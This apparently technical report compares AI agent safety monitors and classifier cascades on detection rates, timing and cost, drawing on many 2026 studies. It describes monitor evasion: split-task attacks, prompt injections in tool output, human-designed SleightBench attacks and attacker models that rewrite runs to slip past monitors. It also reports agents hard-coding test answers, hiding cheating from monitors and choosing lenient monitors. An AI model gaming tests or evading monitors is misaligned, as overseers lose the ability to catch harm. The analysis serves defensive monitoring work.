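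*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (2026) found that between 39% and 58% of the alarms from mainstream agent monitors were false. If 10 in a million trajectories were harmful, a monitor would need a false-positive rate of about 0.001% to keep its share of false alarms even that low. The paper also warns that repeated false alarms make people less willing to respond to later ones, so a high false-positive rate can reduce how many harms people stop.

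Companies avoid most of the cost of human review by having people read very few of the flagged transcripts. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one to two in every thousand. Automated filters and AI summaries narrow these down, and people review about 50. At $5 each, reading all 100,000 would cost $500,000 a week, compared with $250 for 50.

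The filters can also discard real problems, so the whole system's recall can be lower than the monitor's. If the monitor catches 90% of harmful runs, the filters keep half of those, and reviewers recognise 80% of what they read, the whole system catches 36%. Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies report how well the whole process, including human review, detects problems.

OpenAI also sends very few of its agents' internal coding trajectories to review. Pistillo and colleagues put the number at 10 to 100 per million, compared with about one per million or fewer at Anthropic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts from tens of millions of trajectories over five months, many of them from OpenAI's deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. It's impossible to tell from the alert count alone whether serious misbehaviour was very rare or the monitor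 missed it.

### When the flag comes

A flag usually counts the same toward recall and AUC whether the monitor raises it before or after the damage. A late flag may be worth nothing if the action can't be undone, such as sending private data to a stranger. It can still help if the harm is continuing, for example by letting the company cancel a stolen password. Even a flag raised before the action can come too late if a person has to respond. For example, a reviewer who takes an hour to reach a case can't stop a transfer that happens five minutes after the flag.

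In *Control OSWorld*, a monitor that checks every step gets credit only if it flags the step that completes the harmful task or an earlier one. On harmless runs, a flag at any step counts as a false positive.

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues also penalises flags that come too early. It covers two kinds of attack. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking requests. In a prompt injection, a tool's output contains a hostile instruction. Of the roughly 6,200 transcripts, 1,747 are decomposition attacks and their harmless counterparts, and 2,828 contain prompt injections, which the agent follows in some cases and ignores in others. The other 1,644 are the refusal transcripts that many monitors flagged anyway. The 17 monitor configurations are 14 prompted language models and three set-ups of ready-made safety classifiers.

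For every harmful transcript, the benchmark defines a harm window

W = [E, Oₑₓₑ꜀].

E is the first message in which the agent commits to anything harmful. Oₑₓₑ꜀ is the tool call that carries out the overall harmful goal, defined as the first tool call once the agent has committed to that goal. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls between the two. In one 72-message transcript, the agent drafts a fraudulent email at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25 (E), and sends stolen financial data to the attacker at message 68 (Oₑₓₑ꜀). The window runs from message 25 to message 68, so a first flag at message 14 is too early and one at message 71 is too late.

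The table gives results for four of the monitors, all using Gemma 4, with at most 10% false positives.

| What the monitor judges | Split tasks: AUC | Recall | First flag in window | Injections: AUC | Recall | First flag in window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest agent message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% | 0.92 | 82% | 62% |
| Agent's action, given the full transcript | 0.95 | 94% | 43% | 0.99 | 99.7% | 95% |
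| Passages copied from the transcript | 0.95 | 93% | 50% | 0.99 | 99.5% | 90% |
| Intent of the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% | 0.52 | none | none |

Judging the whole conversation gives the highest AUC on split tasks, but on injections it does almost no better than chance. Every injection transcript contains the hostile instruction, even when the agent ignores it, and the monitor reacts to the instruction whatever the agent does. It gave 63% of the harmless transcripts its maximum score, so no threshold had an acceptable false-positive rate.

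On split tasks, the monitors that judge actions have a high AUC but poor timing. Their timing looks even worse when the threshold is set in advance on separate harmless transcripts. The share of first flags that fall in the window then drops from 43% to 21% for the monitor that judges actions with the full transcript, and from 50% to 38% for the one that judges copied passages.

Nearly all of the badly timed flags were early. At most 3% of harmful transcripts got their first flag after the window. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of the early flags and found that 18 were on preparations, such as drafting a fraudulent message, two were on already harmful steps, and one had no good reason.

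An early flag can still prevent all the harm, so the timing scores make these monitors look less protective than they are. However, a monitor that reacts to preparations will also stop agents that would have refused the harmful step. The window's exact position is also uncertain because language models labelled its start on the split tasks. When a second model family labelled 40 transcripts, it picked the same message in only 27. One model also wrote all the agent messages and tool outputs that the researchers added to the existing attack data, so real agents may leave different clues for monitors.

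### Expected harm prevented

None of these measures accounts for how much damage each harmful run would do. A rough formula for the expected harm prevented is

H = Σ nₖ · cₖ · rₖ · qₖ,

where the sum runs over kinds of harm. For each kind k:

- nₖ is the number of harmful runs expected without the monitor.
- cₖ is the cost of the harm in one run.
- rₖ is the share that the monitor flags in time.
- qₖ is the chance that the response to a flag stops the harm.

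Suppose nine of the ten harmful trajectories in the earlier example are mistakes that cost $1,000 each, and the tenth is a theft that costs $1 million. A monitor that catches only the nine mistakes has 90% recall but prevents less than 1% of the harm. At a 1% false-positive rate, its reviews would cost $50,000 to save at most $9,000. Catching only the theft would lower recall to 10% but could prevent 99% of the harm.

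*ScopeJudge* (2026) deals with a similar imbalance in agents that test computer security and must stay within agreed limits. If the monitor misses a violation, the agent carries it out. A false alarm takes up a person's time, and too many can lead people to approve requests without reading them. The paper therefore recommends one setting that keeps recall high at low cost and another that raises recall as far as possible without too many false alarms, instead of the setting with the best F1 score.

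Nobody has good values for the rarest and worst harms, which weakens the formula, but it is still useful for finding a break-even point. If review costs $5,600 per harmful trajectory caught, it pays for itself only if catching one prevents more than $5,600 of harm on average.

### From test results to real use

A company can't easily measure recall on its own traffic when harm is rare. In the million-trajectory example, the monitor misses one harmful trajectory among the roughly 990,000 it doesn't flag. Reading 1,000 of these at random would cost $5,000 and have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. In practice, the company has to plant harmful examples or rely on a benchmark, and both may differ from the harms that actually occur.

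The way researchers build a test can greatly change the result. *Simple Features Beat Most AI Control Monitors* (2026) looked at tests in which a monitor must tell honest programs from programs with a hidden backdoor. At a 2% false positive rate, a Claude Sonnet 5 monitor caught 85% of the backdoors in the original test, but 6% in a rebuilt version where Sonnet 5 wrote both kinds of program. Among backdoors that the researchers had checked, the figures were 74% and 72%. The 6% figure is therefore probably due more to attempted backdoors that didn't work than to a failure of the monitor.

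Unfamiliar behaviour can change both a monitor's recall and its false positive rate. Ferrao and Kumar set thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless trajectories on their main benchmarks, then tried the monitors on agents that cheated at programming tasks, for example by hard-coding the answers to visible tests. The larger Gleipnir monitor flagged 28% of the cheating runs, compared with 87.4% recall on the main benchmarks. More than half of the cheating runs came from one problem, where honest and dishonest runs looked very similar. The monitor flagged 60% of the cheating runs on the other problems.

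Kimi K3, the larger model that Gleipnir learned from, flagged 53% of the cheating runs. It also flagged 6% of the legitimate ones, even though its threshold was meant to flag 1%. At that rate, the million-trajectory example would produce 60,000 false alarms instead of 10,000, and reviewing them would cost $300,000 instead of $50,000.

Benchmark recall is an even weaker guide when an agent or a person is trying to get past the monitor. One way to measure resistance is to count successful attacks per unit of effort, such as an attempt or an hour of work. Pramod and colleagues took 40 harmful injection transcripts and 40 harmful split-task transcripts that a monitor had caught, and gave an attacking model up to five tries to get each one past the monitor. The attacker got none of the injections and one of the split tasks past the monitor that judges actions with the full transcript, at its 10%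 false-positive setting.

However, the attacker in that test could not change what the agent did. Ferrao and Kumar tested monitors on SleightBench, a set of 40 attacks that people designed around the blind spots of strong monitors. The larger Gleipnir monitor's pAUROC@20 was 0.299, compared with 0.951 on the main benchmarks. They report that Claude Opus 4.6, even with extended reasoning, never caught 20 of the 40 attacks at a 1% false-positive rate. A count of successful attacks therefore depends on the attacker's skill and freedom as much as on the monitor's quality. It also leaves out accidents, such as an agent deleting the wrong files.

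Some agents already respond to how they are monitored. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), most of the tested models consistently chose the most lenient monitor when given a choice. This doesn't show that they could fool a monitor they had not chosen. Training is a more direct concern because, as Ferrao and Kumar note, agents rewarded for avoiding flags can learn to hide their cheating. A monitor's recall before such training may then be a poor guide to its recall afterwards.

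## Plotting safety against monitoring cost

Plotting each monitor as a point, with cost on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, helps to narrow down a long list of monitors. A monitor drops off the list if another costs no more, provides at least as much safety, and is strictly better on at least one of the two. The remaining monitors make up the cost-safety frontier.

### Building the plot

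Points on the plot are comparable only if every monitor judges the same trajectories at the same false-positive rate and all costs are calculated from the same price list. Pramod and colleagues define their frontier by plotting the share of harmful transcripts detected at a fixed false-positive rate against the cost per transcript.

The limit on the false-positive rate also determines which monitors can appear on the plot. Some monitors give their highest score to so many harmless transcripts that even the strictest threshold exceeds the limit. Most of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues tested had a usable threshold at a 10% limit, but at 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type had none.

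A small comparison in *AutoRAS* (2026), a paper on building robust agent systems, shows how points are eliminated from the plot. Four language models looked for failures in 100 agent runs. People had checked each run for nine types of failure, which gave 900 yes-or-no answers to compare the models' answers against. The counts below are calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | Cost | Correct answers out of 900 |
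|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | $0.17 | 866 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $0.31 | 854 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | $3.62 | 869 |
| GPT-5.4 | $4.89 | 868 |

DeepSeek and Gemini form the frontier. Gemini costs 21 times as much as DeepSeek and gets three more answers right. GPT-4o-mini, the paper's default, is off the frontier because DeepSeek is both cheaper and more accurate. GPT-5.4 is also off the frontier, but only by one answer, so a slightly different set of runs could have put it on.

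### Assigning cases at random

Suppose monitor A costs $1 per 1,000 trajectories and catches 60% of the harmful ones, while monitor B costs $20 and catches 90%. Both flag 1% of harmless trajectories. A company could send each trajectory to B with probability p and to A otherwise. On average, it would get

cost = (1 − p) · $1 + p · $20

recall = (1 − p) · 60% + p · 90%,

and the false-positive rate would stay at 1%. With p = 0.5, the cost is $10.50 and the recall 75%, exactly halfway between the two monitors. Raising p from 0 to 1 reaches every point on the straight line from A to B. *FROC* (2024) proves a more general version, in which random assignment among three classifiers reaches any combination of recall and false-positive rate in the triangle between them.

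If we add monitor C, which costs $12 and catches 70%, it is on the frontier only when each monitor is used alone. Sending 40% of cases to B and the rest to A costs $8.60 and catches 72%, which beats C on both axes. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) leaves out such points when it plots the accuracy of coding agents against cost, which removes GPT-4 used on its own.

This rule can remove many points while barely changing the frontier. On one question-answering benchmark, *Which Model for Which Role?* (2026) found 15 ways of assigning models to the roles in an agent system that no other assignment beat on both cost and quality. A mixture could match or beat nine of them, but the remaining six still accounted for more than 99.9% of the area under the frontier.

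Mixing only works if the agent can't tell which monitor will read its work. Otherwise it could save its harmful actions for A, and recall would fall back to 60%. Sending the most suspicious cases to B should work better than assigning cases at random, so the line from A to B is usually a lower limit on what the pair can achieve.

### Reading the slope

The slope of the frontier is the safety gained per extra dollar. From A to B, recall rises by 30 percentage points for an extra $19 per 1,000 trajectories, or about 1.6 points per dollar.

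Whether that is a good deal depends on how common and how costly harm is. Suppose 10 in every million trajectories are harmful and catching one prevents L dollars of harm. For 1,000 trajectories, the net benefit of a monitor with recall r and cost C is then

0.01 · L · r − C.

Review costs are about the same for A and B because their false-positive rates are equal. If L is $10,000, A is worth $59 and B $70. If L is $5,000, A is worth $29 and B $25. The two are worth the same when L is about $6,300. A half-and-half mixture is always worth the average of the two, so it is never the best option for a company that can afford either monitor. Mixing is useful when the budget is fixed and B is too expensive to run on everything.

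*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* applies the same reasoning to the plot of recall against false positives. It draws lines whose slope depends on the cost of each kind of error and on how common each class is, then picks the classifier that reaches the highest line.

The first dollars spent on monitoring usually buy the most safety. *Control Tax* (Terekhov, Liu and colleagues) also plots monitor safety against deployment cost, and reports that most of the safety is available at a fraction of the full cost.

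A logarithmic cost axis can hide these diminishing returns. On such an axis, each equal step to the right multiplies the cost by the same factor. Consider four invented monitors:

| Cost per 1,000 trajectories | Recall | Extra cost per added point of recall |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 50% | |
| $1 | 60% | $0.09 |
| $10 | 70% | $0.90 |
| $100 | 80% | $9.00 |

On a logarithmic cost axis, these points form a straight line that looks like steady progress, even though each further point of recall costs ten times as much as the last. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) criticizes OpenAI's charts of its reasoning models for this. It also notes that two of the models, o1 and o3, never appeared at the same cost, so the chart couldn't show which performed better at a given cost. Testing each monitor at several settings, such as different lengths of reasoning, would avoid this problem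 by making their costs overlap.

Still, a logarithmic axis is often the only practical choice. The monitors in the comparison by Ferrao and Kumar cost between $0.04 and $95 per 1,000 evaluations. On an ordinary axis, every monitor under $2 would fall in the leftmost 2% of the plot.

### How the Gleipnir monitors work

Ferrao and Kumar's study, published in November 2026, is the most detailed comparison of this kind. Its own monitors, Gleipnir 4B and Gleipnir 27B, each read an instruction and a trajectory once. At the point where the model would write its answer, it has computed a number for every possible next token. The monitor takes the number for "0" (benign), z₀, and the number for "1" (harmful), z₁, and turns them into a score:

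s = e^z₁ / (e^z₀ + e^z₁).

The score is 0.5 if the two numbers are equal and about 0.88 if z₁ is larger by 2. Such scores rarely tie, so a company can place the threshold almost anywhere.

The score's format matters even before training. Ferrao and Kumar asked an ordinary model with 9 billion parameters for a whole-number score from 0 to 10. Its pAUROC@20 (average recall at false-positive rates up to 20%) was 0.486, averaged over their six main benchmarks. It rose to 0.698 when they instead used the probability the model gave to answering "1". Rounding those probabilities to one decimal place lowered pAUROC@20 by only 0.014, so coarseness explains little of the difference. They suggest that a score from 0 to 10 mixes up how sure the model is with how bad the behaviour would be.

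For training, a much larger model called Kimi K3 read 8,688 trajectories with a detailed description of harmful behaviour. It gave each one a probability p of being harmful, without writing any reasoning. Ferrao and Kumar threw out the 852 trajectories where Kimi K3's verdict disagreed with the dataset's own label. They then trained the small models to minimise

−p · log s − (1 − p) · log(1 − s),

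which is lowest when the monitor's score s equals p. The small model therefore learns which cases the large model found doubtful, as well as which ones it thought were harmful.

Copying probabilities helped the smaller monitor, which scored an average of 0.792 over three training runs, compared with 0.716 when it learned from plain harmful-or-benign labels. The 27B monitor did about equally well either way (0.909 and 0.904), though with only one run of each. Its base model already scored 0.890 with no training as a monitor.

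### A flat frontier on six benchmarks

The six main benchmarks contain 6,395 trajectories, about half of them harmful, and Ferrao and Kumar used none of them for training. The table shows some of the results. Gleipnir's cost is based on the on-demand rent of one chip. The scores and costs for the Claude models come from an earlier study by Sinha and colleagues. They had those models write a rationale first and did not report recall at 1%.

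| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 evaluations | pAUROC@20 | Recall at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 4B | $0.09 | 0.770 | 61% |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | $0.18 | 0.896 | 76% |
| Mercury Decide | $0.18 | 0.883 | 82% |
| d1-ultra | $0.35 | 0.893 | 84% |
| Gleipnir 27B | $0.41 | 0.951 | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | $25.12 | 0.908 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $58.85 | 0.929 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $94.79 | 0.942 | |

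Gleipnir 27B scored 0.951, while the strongest reasoning monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.942 at 229 times the cost. On these benchmarks, the frontier ends at 41 cents, and spending more doesn't measurably improve the score.

Below that price, the frontier depends on the safety measure. pplx-decider v1.2 costs less than Mercury Decide and d1-ultra and scores higher on pAUROC@20, so neither is on the frontier by that measure. Both have much higher recall at 1%, however, which puts them on the frontier when recall is the measure. The recall column is more useful for a company that can review few false alarms.

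Gleipnir's lead of 0.009 over Claude Opus is too small to mean much, because the 95% interval for its score of 0.951 runs from 0.941 to 0.960. That score also comes from a lower-precision version used to save money, and the same monitor scored 0.935 at normal precision. One task accounts for that whole difference and nearly all of Gleipnir's lead over Kimi K3. In it, an agent books flights for conference visitors and favours an expensive airline, though the user had left the choice to the agent. Ferrao and Kumar themselves doubt that these runs are clearly harmful. Without that task, Gleipnir 27B scores 0.972 and Kimi K3 scores 0.969.

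### A steep frontier on evasive attacks

SleightBench, the set of 40 attacks that people designed to exploit monitors' blind spots, gives a very different plot. It also has 43 harmless trajectories, most of them copies of the attacks without the harmful part. The trajectories are about twice as long as those in the main benchmarks, so each evaluation costs about twice as much.

| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 evaluations | pAUROC@20 | 95% interval | Attacks caught at 1% false positives |
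|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 4B | $0.19 | 0.209 | 0.11–0.35 | 3 of 40 |
| pplx-decider v1.3 | $0.35 | 0.397 | 0.28–0.53 | 11 of 40 |
| Gleipnir 27B | $0.77 | 0.299 | 0.19–0.45 | 8 of 40 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | $15.49 | 0.734 | 0.60–0.87 | 22 of 40 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $30.98 | 0.515 | 0.33–0.71 | 6 of 40 |
| Kimi K3 | $46.48 | 0.402 | 0.26–0.57 | 0 of 40 |
| GPT-5.5 | $77.49 | 0.404 | 0.24–0.61 | 6 of 40 |

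Every monitor that cost less than $2 per 1,000 evaluations scored between 0.19 and 0.40, where guessing scores 0.1. GPT-6.1 Terra, also with a single-token answer, scored 0.734 at $15.49. Using it on a million trajectories of this length would cost about $15,500, less than a third of the $50,000 review bill in the earlier example with a 1% false-positive rate. The better monitor could easily be worth buying.

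More expensive monitors were not reliably better at detection, however. Three monitors that cost two to five times as much as GPT-6.1 Terra all scored lower. Training the 27B model as a monitor raised its score by only 0.036 here, compared with 0.061 on the main benchmarks. The gain was probably smaller because the training data contained no attacks designed to fool a monitor.

The results differ on the reward-hacking test, which has 124 runs in which coding agents cheated on programming problems and 1,823 legitimate runs. Each monitor kept the threshold that had flagged 1% of harmless trajectories on the main benchmarks. The costs below also come from those benchmarks.

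| Monitor | Cost per 1,000 evaluations | pAUROC@20 | Cheating runs flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleipnir 4B | $0.09 | 0.283 | 2% | 0.2% |
| pplx-decider v1.3 | $0.18 | 0.597 | 17% | 0.7% |
| Gleipnir 27B | $0.41 | 0.673 | 28% | 1.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.84 | 0.610 | 7% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K3 | $25.12 | 0.652 | 53% | 6.0% |

Kimi K3 caught the most cheating, but it also flagged over five times as many legitimate runs as Gleipnir 27B, so their catch rates shouldn't be plotted together. On pAUROC@20, which compares them at the same false-positive rates, Kimi K3 scored slightly lower than Gleipnir 27B and cost 60 times as much. The frontier therefore rises steeply from Gleipnir 4B to pplx-decider and is roughly flat after that. The intervals are very wide, though. Gleipnir 27B's runs from 0.50 to 0.93 because one problem accounted for more than half of the cheating.

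Ferrao and Kumar also let the monitor read the messages in which agents explained what they were doing, but the extra text didn't help. On 23 cheating runs with such messages, Gleipnir 27B's median score fell from 0.29 to 0.22. The explanations seem to have made the cheating look more acceptable.

The same pattern appears in tests by Pramod and colleagues, who ran identical prompts on four sizes of Qwen3.5. Larger models generally cost more per token, so this table's rows run from cheap to expensive. Recall is measured with at most 10% false positives.

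| Model size (parameters) | Split tasks: recall when judging actions | Injections: recall when judging actions | Injections: AUC when judging the whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 78% | 46% | 0.71 |
| 4 billion | 90% | 73% | 0.58 |
| 9 billion | 93% | 88% | 0.59 |
| 27 billion | 95% | 99.8% | 0.61 |

When a user splits a task into innocent-looking requests, most of the gain from using a larger monitor comes from moving to the 4-billion-parameter model. For instructions hidden in tool outputs, recall keeps rising up to the largest model. But if the monitor judges the intent of the whole conversation instead of the agent's actions, a larger model doesn't help it catch these hidden instructions.

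It is safer to draw a separate plot for each kind of harm and weight the results by potential damage, because an average over benchmarks can hide the one threat for which a better monitor matters. A company that looked only at the six main benchmarks would conclude that no monitor above 41 cents is worth buying, which would be a serious mistake for evasive attacks.

### Prices from different sources

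The factor of 229 compares the API price of Claude Opus with the cost of running Gleipnir on a rented chip. The hosted price for Gleipnir's untrained base model is $1.85 per 1,000 evaluations. At that price, Gleipnir would be about 51 times cheaper than Claude Opus, and self-hosting accounts for the remaining factor of 4.5. Self-hosting the base model would cost about as much as self-hosting Gleipnir, so the saving came from the short answer, the smaller model and the efficient server, not from the training that improved detection.

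The rental price alone can change which monitors are on the frontier. With the long-term rental discount, Gleipnir 27B costs $0.18 per 1,000 evaluations on the main benchmarks, which pushes Mercury Decide and d1-ultra off the frontier. On SleightBench, pplx-decider v1.3 beats Gleipnir on both safety and cost at the on-demand price, but at the discounted price Gleipnir is slightly cheaper and returns to the frontier.

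List prices can be misleading too. Ferrao and Kumar ran pplx-decider v1.2 on a chip rented on demand, using the code that Perplexity publishes, and it cost 8.2 times the list price. Perplexity may have faster software of its own, or it may be selling below cost, in which case the price could rise.

Model size is not a reliable substitute for price. Kapoor and colleagues cite two models that used about the same number of parameters per token, although one cost twice as much as the other from the same provider in June 2024. They recommend dollar costs for anyone choosing a system to use, and measures such as computing power for researchers comparing designs.

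Published dollar figures can be wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) recalculated the costs of several hundred agent runs from token records and a single price list. The typical published figure was accurate, but one run listed at $489 had cost about $42, apparently because the records counted cached tokens twice. For 16 runs of another model, the published costs were five times too high at current prices because they were based on an old price list. Monitors that reread a transcript rely heavily on caching, so double counting could inflate their costs too.

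The choice of test cases can also bias cost estimates. Srinivasan and Menzies found that the hardest programming tasks cost agents 1.7 times as much per attempt as tasks of medium difficulty. The medium tasks are the most useful for telling agents apart, but estimating costs from them alone understated the full cost by about 20%. Someone estimating the cost of a monitor should therefore use a random sample of their own agents' trajectories, without excluding the long ones.

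### Small samples and easy tests

Srinivasan and Menzies studied plots of agents' accuracy, but the same statistics apply to monitors. Across seven benchmarks, the frontiers had 35 steps from one agent to the next more expensive one. For 27 of those steps, the data weren't enough to establish that the more expensive agent was more accurate.

Small benchmarks make this almost unavoidable. Suppose two monitors disagree on m attacks, and every disagreement favours the same monitor. If they were equally good, a result at least this one-sided would have probability 2 · (1/2)^m, which is below 5% only when m is at least 6. With n attacks, the usual test therefore can't confirm a gap smaller than 6/n, and this minimum is larger if some disagreements favour the other monitor.

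For SleightBench's 40 attacks, 6/n is 15 percentage points. The gap between pplx-decider v1.3 and Gleipnir 27B is three attacks, or 7.5 points, so their order could be luck. GPT-6.1 Terra's lead over pplx-decider is 11 attacks, which is much less likely to be. Having only 43 harmless trajectories adds more noise. A 1% false positive limit then allows no false positives, so one harmless trajectory with a high score can ruin a monitor's result. This is why Kimi K3 caught no attacks, even though its pAUROC@20 was about the same as pplx-decider's.

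Error bars don't always cover this problem. Those in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which supplied the data for Srinivasan and Menzies, span the lowest to the highest result in repeated runs. They show how much an agent's results vary on the same tasks, but not how much the results would change with different tasks.

A difference in scores may be real even if it isn't statistically significant. On one programming benchmark, the best agent cost five times as much as another and scored 14.6 points higher, but the score difference wasn't significant. Srinivasan and Menzies treat the cheaper agent as worth testing further, not as equally good. That caution matters even more for monitors, because a company that wrongly assumes two monitors are equal and picks the weaker one will miss more harm.

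Easy tests can also make a frontier look flat. Gleipnir 27B scored 0.992 or higher on four of the six main benchmarks, so even a perfect monitor could hardly do better on those four. The benchmarks also exclude trajectories longer than 28,000 tokens, which removed 650 of the 1,500 in one benchmark. On the rest of that benchmark, Kimi K3 scored 0.663 on the shortest quarter of trajectories and 0.499 on the longest. More expensive monitors might be worth their price on long runs, but these results can't show whether they are.

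The comparison also leaves out many of the strongest models. Among leading American developers, only OpenAI lets customers see the token probabilities needed for a single-token score, and only for models that can answer without reasoning. Ferrao and Kumar therefore couldn't test GPT-6.2 Astra this way.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

Researchers often choose a monitor's threshold on the same trajectories they use to report results. Pramod and colleagues checked how much this inflates a monitor's results by setting thresholds on 500 random samples of harmless transcripts and testing on the rest. Average recall on split tasks barely changed, but the share of harmful transcripts first flagged in the harm window, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harm, was about 12 percentage points lower.

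Recall always rises as the threshold gets looser, so the best threshold for recall is the loosest one that meets the limit on false positives. But a looser threshold can make timing worse by moving the first flag to before the window. Searching the test data for the threshold with the best timing therefore favors thresholds that did well by chance.

Setting thresholds in advance rather than choosing them on the test data can reverse the order of two monitors. With thresholds chosen on the test data, a monitor that read the full transcript placed its first flag in the window for 43% of the harmful split-task transcripts, compared with 33% for one that read only the latest message. With thresholds set in advance, the full-transcript monitor averaged 26% over the 500 samples and the single-message monitor averaged 33%. The single-message monitor also costs less, so the full-transcript monitor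 would no longer be on the frontier for timing.

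## Cheap screening followed by expensive review

A company that can't afford to run its best monitor on every case can use a cascade, in which a cheap monitor checks everything and the better one checks only what the cheap one flags. Anthropic used a cascade to cut the computing cost of its chat safeguards more than 40-fold, with no sign that they became easier to get past. Agents are harder to monitor this way than chats because their transcripts are longer and their harmful actions often look like ordinary work.

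### What a cascade costs and what it catches

In a two-stage cascade, the first stage judges every case at a cost of c₁ each, and the second stage judges only the escalated cases, at a cost of c₂ each. If the escalation rate is e, the expected cost per case is

C = c₁ + e · c₂.

Suppose a share π of all cases is harmful, and the first stage flags a share r₁ of the harmful cases and f₁ of the harmless ones. Then

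e = π · r₁ + (1 − π) · f₁.

When only 10 cases in a million are harmful, e is almost exactly f₁, so the cost of the second stage depends on how often the first stage flags harmless work. The cascade costs less than running the second stage on everything as long as e is below 1 − c₁/c₂.

The cascade flags a harmful case only if both stages flag it, so its recall is

R = r₁ · r₂,

where r₂ is the second stage's recall on the harmful cases that the first stage passes on. Since r₂ can't exceed 1, R can't exceed r₁. The second stage never reads the cases that the first stage lets through, so it can't correct those mistakes, however good it is. False-positive rates multiply in the same way.

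Monitors A and B from the earlier example cost $1 and $20 per 1,000 trajectories. With a looser threshold than before, A might flag 92% of harmful trajectories and 10% of harmless ones. The table compares this cascade with two ways of improving it. The recall figures are invented, and the overall false-positive rate is 1% in every row.

| | First-stage recall | Escalation rate | Second-stage recall on escalated cases | Cost per 1,000 | Overall recall |
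|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 92% | 10% | 95% | $3 | 87% |
| A, then a perfect monitor costing $100 | 92% | 10% | 100% | $11 | 92% |
| A with a looser threshold, then B | 98% | 25% | 94% | $6 | 92% |

Assigning trajectories to A and B at random would catch only 63% for $3. Loosening the first stage and buying a perfect second stage both raise recall to 92%, but loosening the first stage costs about half as much.

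B catches 95% of the harmful cases it receives here, compared with 90% when it works alone. That is plausible because it can use a looser threshold in the cascade. Alone, B is allowed to flag only 1% of harmless trajectories. In the cascade, A has already cleared 90% of them, so B can flag 10% of the rest and stay within the same limit.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

The formula can be checked against a real system. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the classifiers that stop people from using its chat models to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The previous generation judged prompts and answers separately, and had an overhead of 23.7% in its original 2025 test.

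The researchers first replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which judges the answer in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. This made the system harder to evade, but it used 50% more compute because a larger model now read the answers.

They then built a two-stage version. Its first stage cost about a third as much as its second, and it escalated about 10% of traffic. With c₂ = 1, the formula gives

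C = 1/3 + 0.10 · 1 = 0.433.

The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of this cost, matching the share Cunningham and colleagues report. Even at a 10% escalation rate, most of the money went on screening, so the obvious next step was to make the first stage cheaper.

The two-stage system as a whole was 5.4 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. The cascade accounts for less than half of that saving, since a cost of 0.433 is only 2.3 times lower than running the second stage on everything. Cunningham and colleagues credit their updated second-stage classifier alone with a threefold reduction. (Multiplying 3 by 2.3 gives 6.9, so the rounded figures don't quite fit together.)

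The first stage of the final system is a probe that costs almost nothing and escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The formula then gives a cost of 0.055, which is 7.9 times lower than 0.433 and consistent with the reported reduction of roughly eightfold.

Anthropic paid people, known as red-teamers, to attack all four versions. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

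| System | Relative computing cost | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Per 1,000 red-teaming queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

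The last system is over 40 times cheaper than the exchange classifier. It also has the lowest vulnerability rate, but that rate is based on only one vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. At the oldest system's rate, the same number of queries would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and Anthropic changed the rewards and half of the questions along the way. The evidence that the last system costs less is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is safer.

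Anthropic estimates that the final system would add roughly 1% to computing costs on Claude Opus 4.0 traffic. This is consistent with the other figures, since 3.5% of the old 23.7% overhead is 0.8%. The percentage would be higher for a cheaper chat model, because the classifier would cost the same to run while the model would cost less.

### How the probe works

Cunningham and colleagues' probe reads the chat model's activations, the numbers that the model computes anyway for every token at each of its layers. It multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

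p = σ(w · ψ + b),

where ψ holds the activations from all layers, w the weights and b a constant. The function σ turns the sum into a probability of harm between 0 and 1.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion operations, or 21,000 times as many.

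Training the probe is harder, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token as it arrives. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless text and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues therefore give most weight in training to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. They also average its raw scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger a flag. Each change lowered the share of attacks that got through, and combining them worked best.

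The probe's score still counts after escalation. The final system adds 55% of the probe's raw score to 45% of the classifier's and bases its decision on the total, so a strong probe score can outweigh a weak classifier score.

### Two thresholds on Gemini

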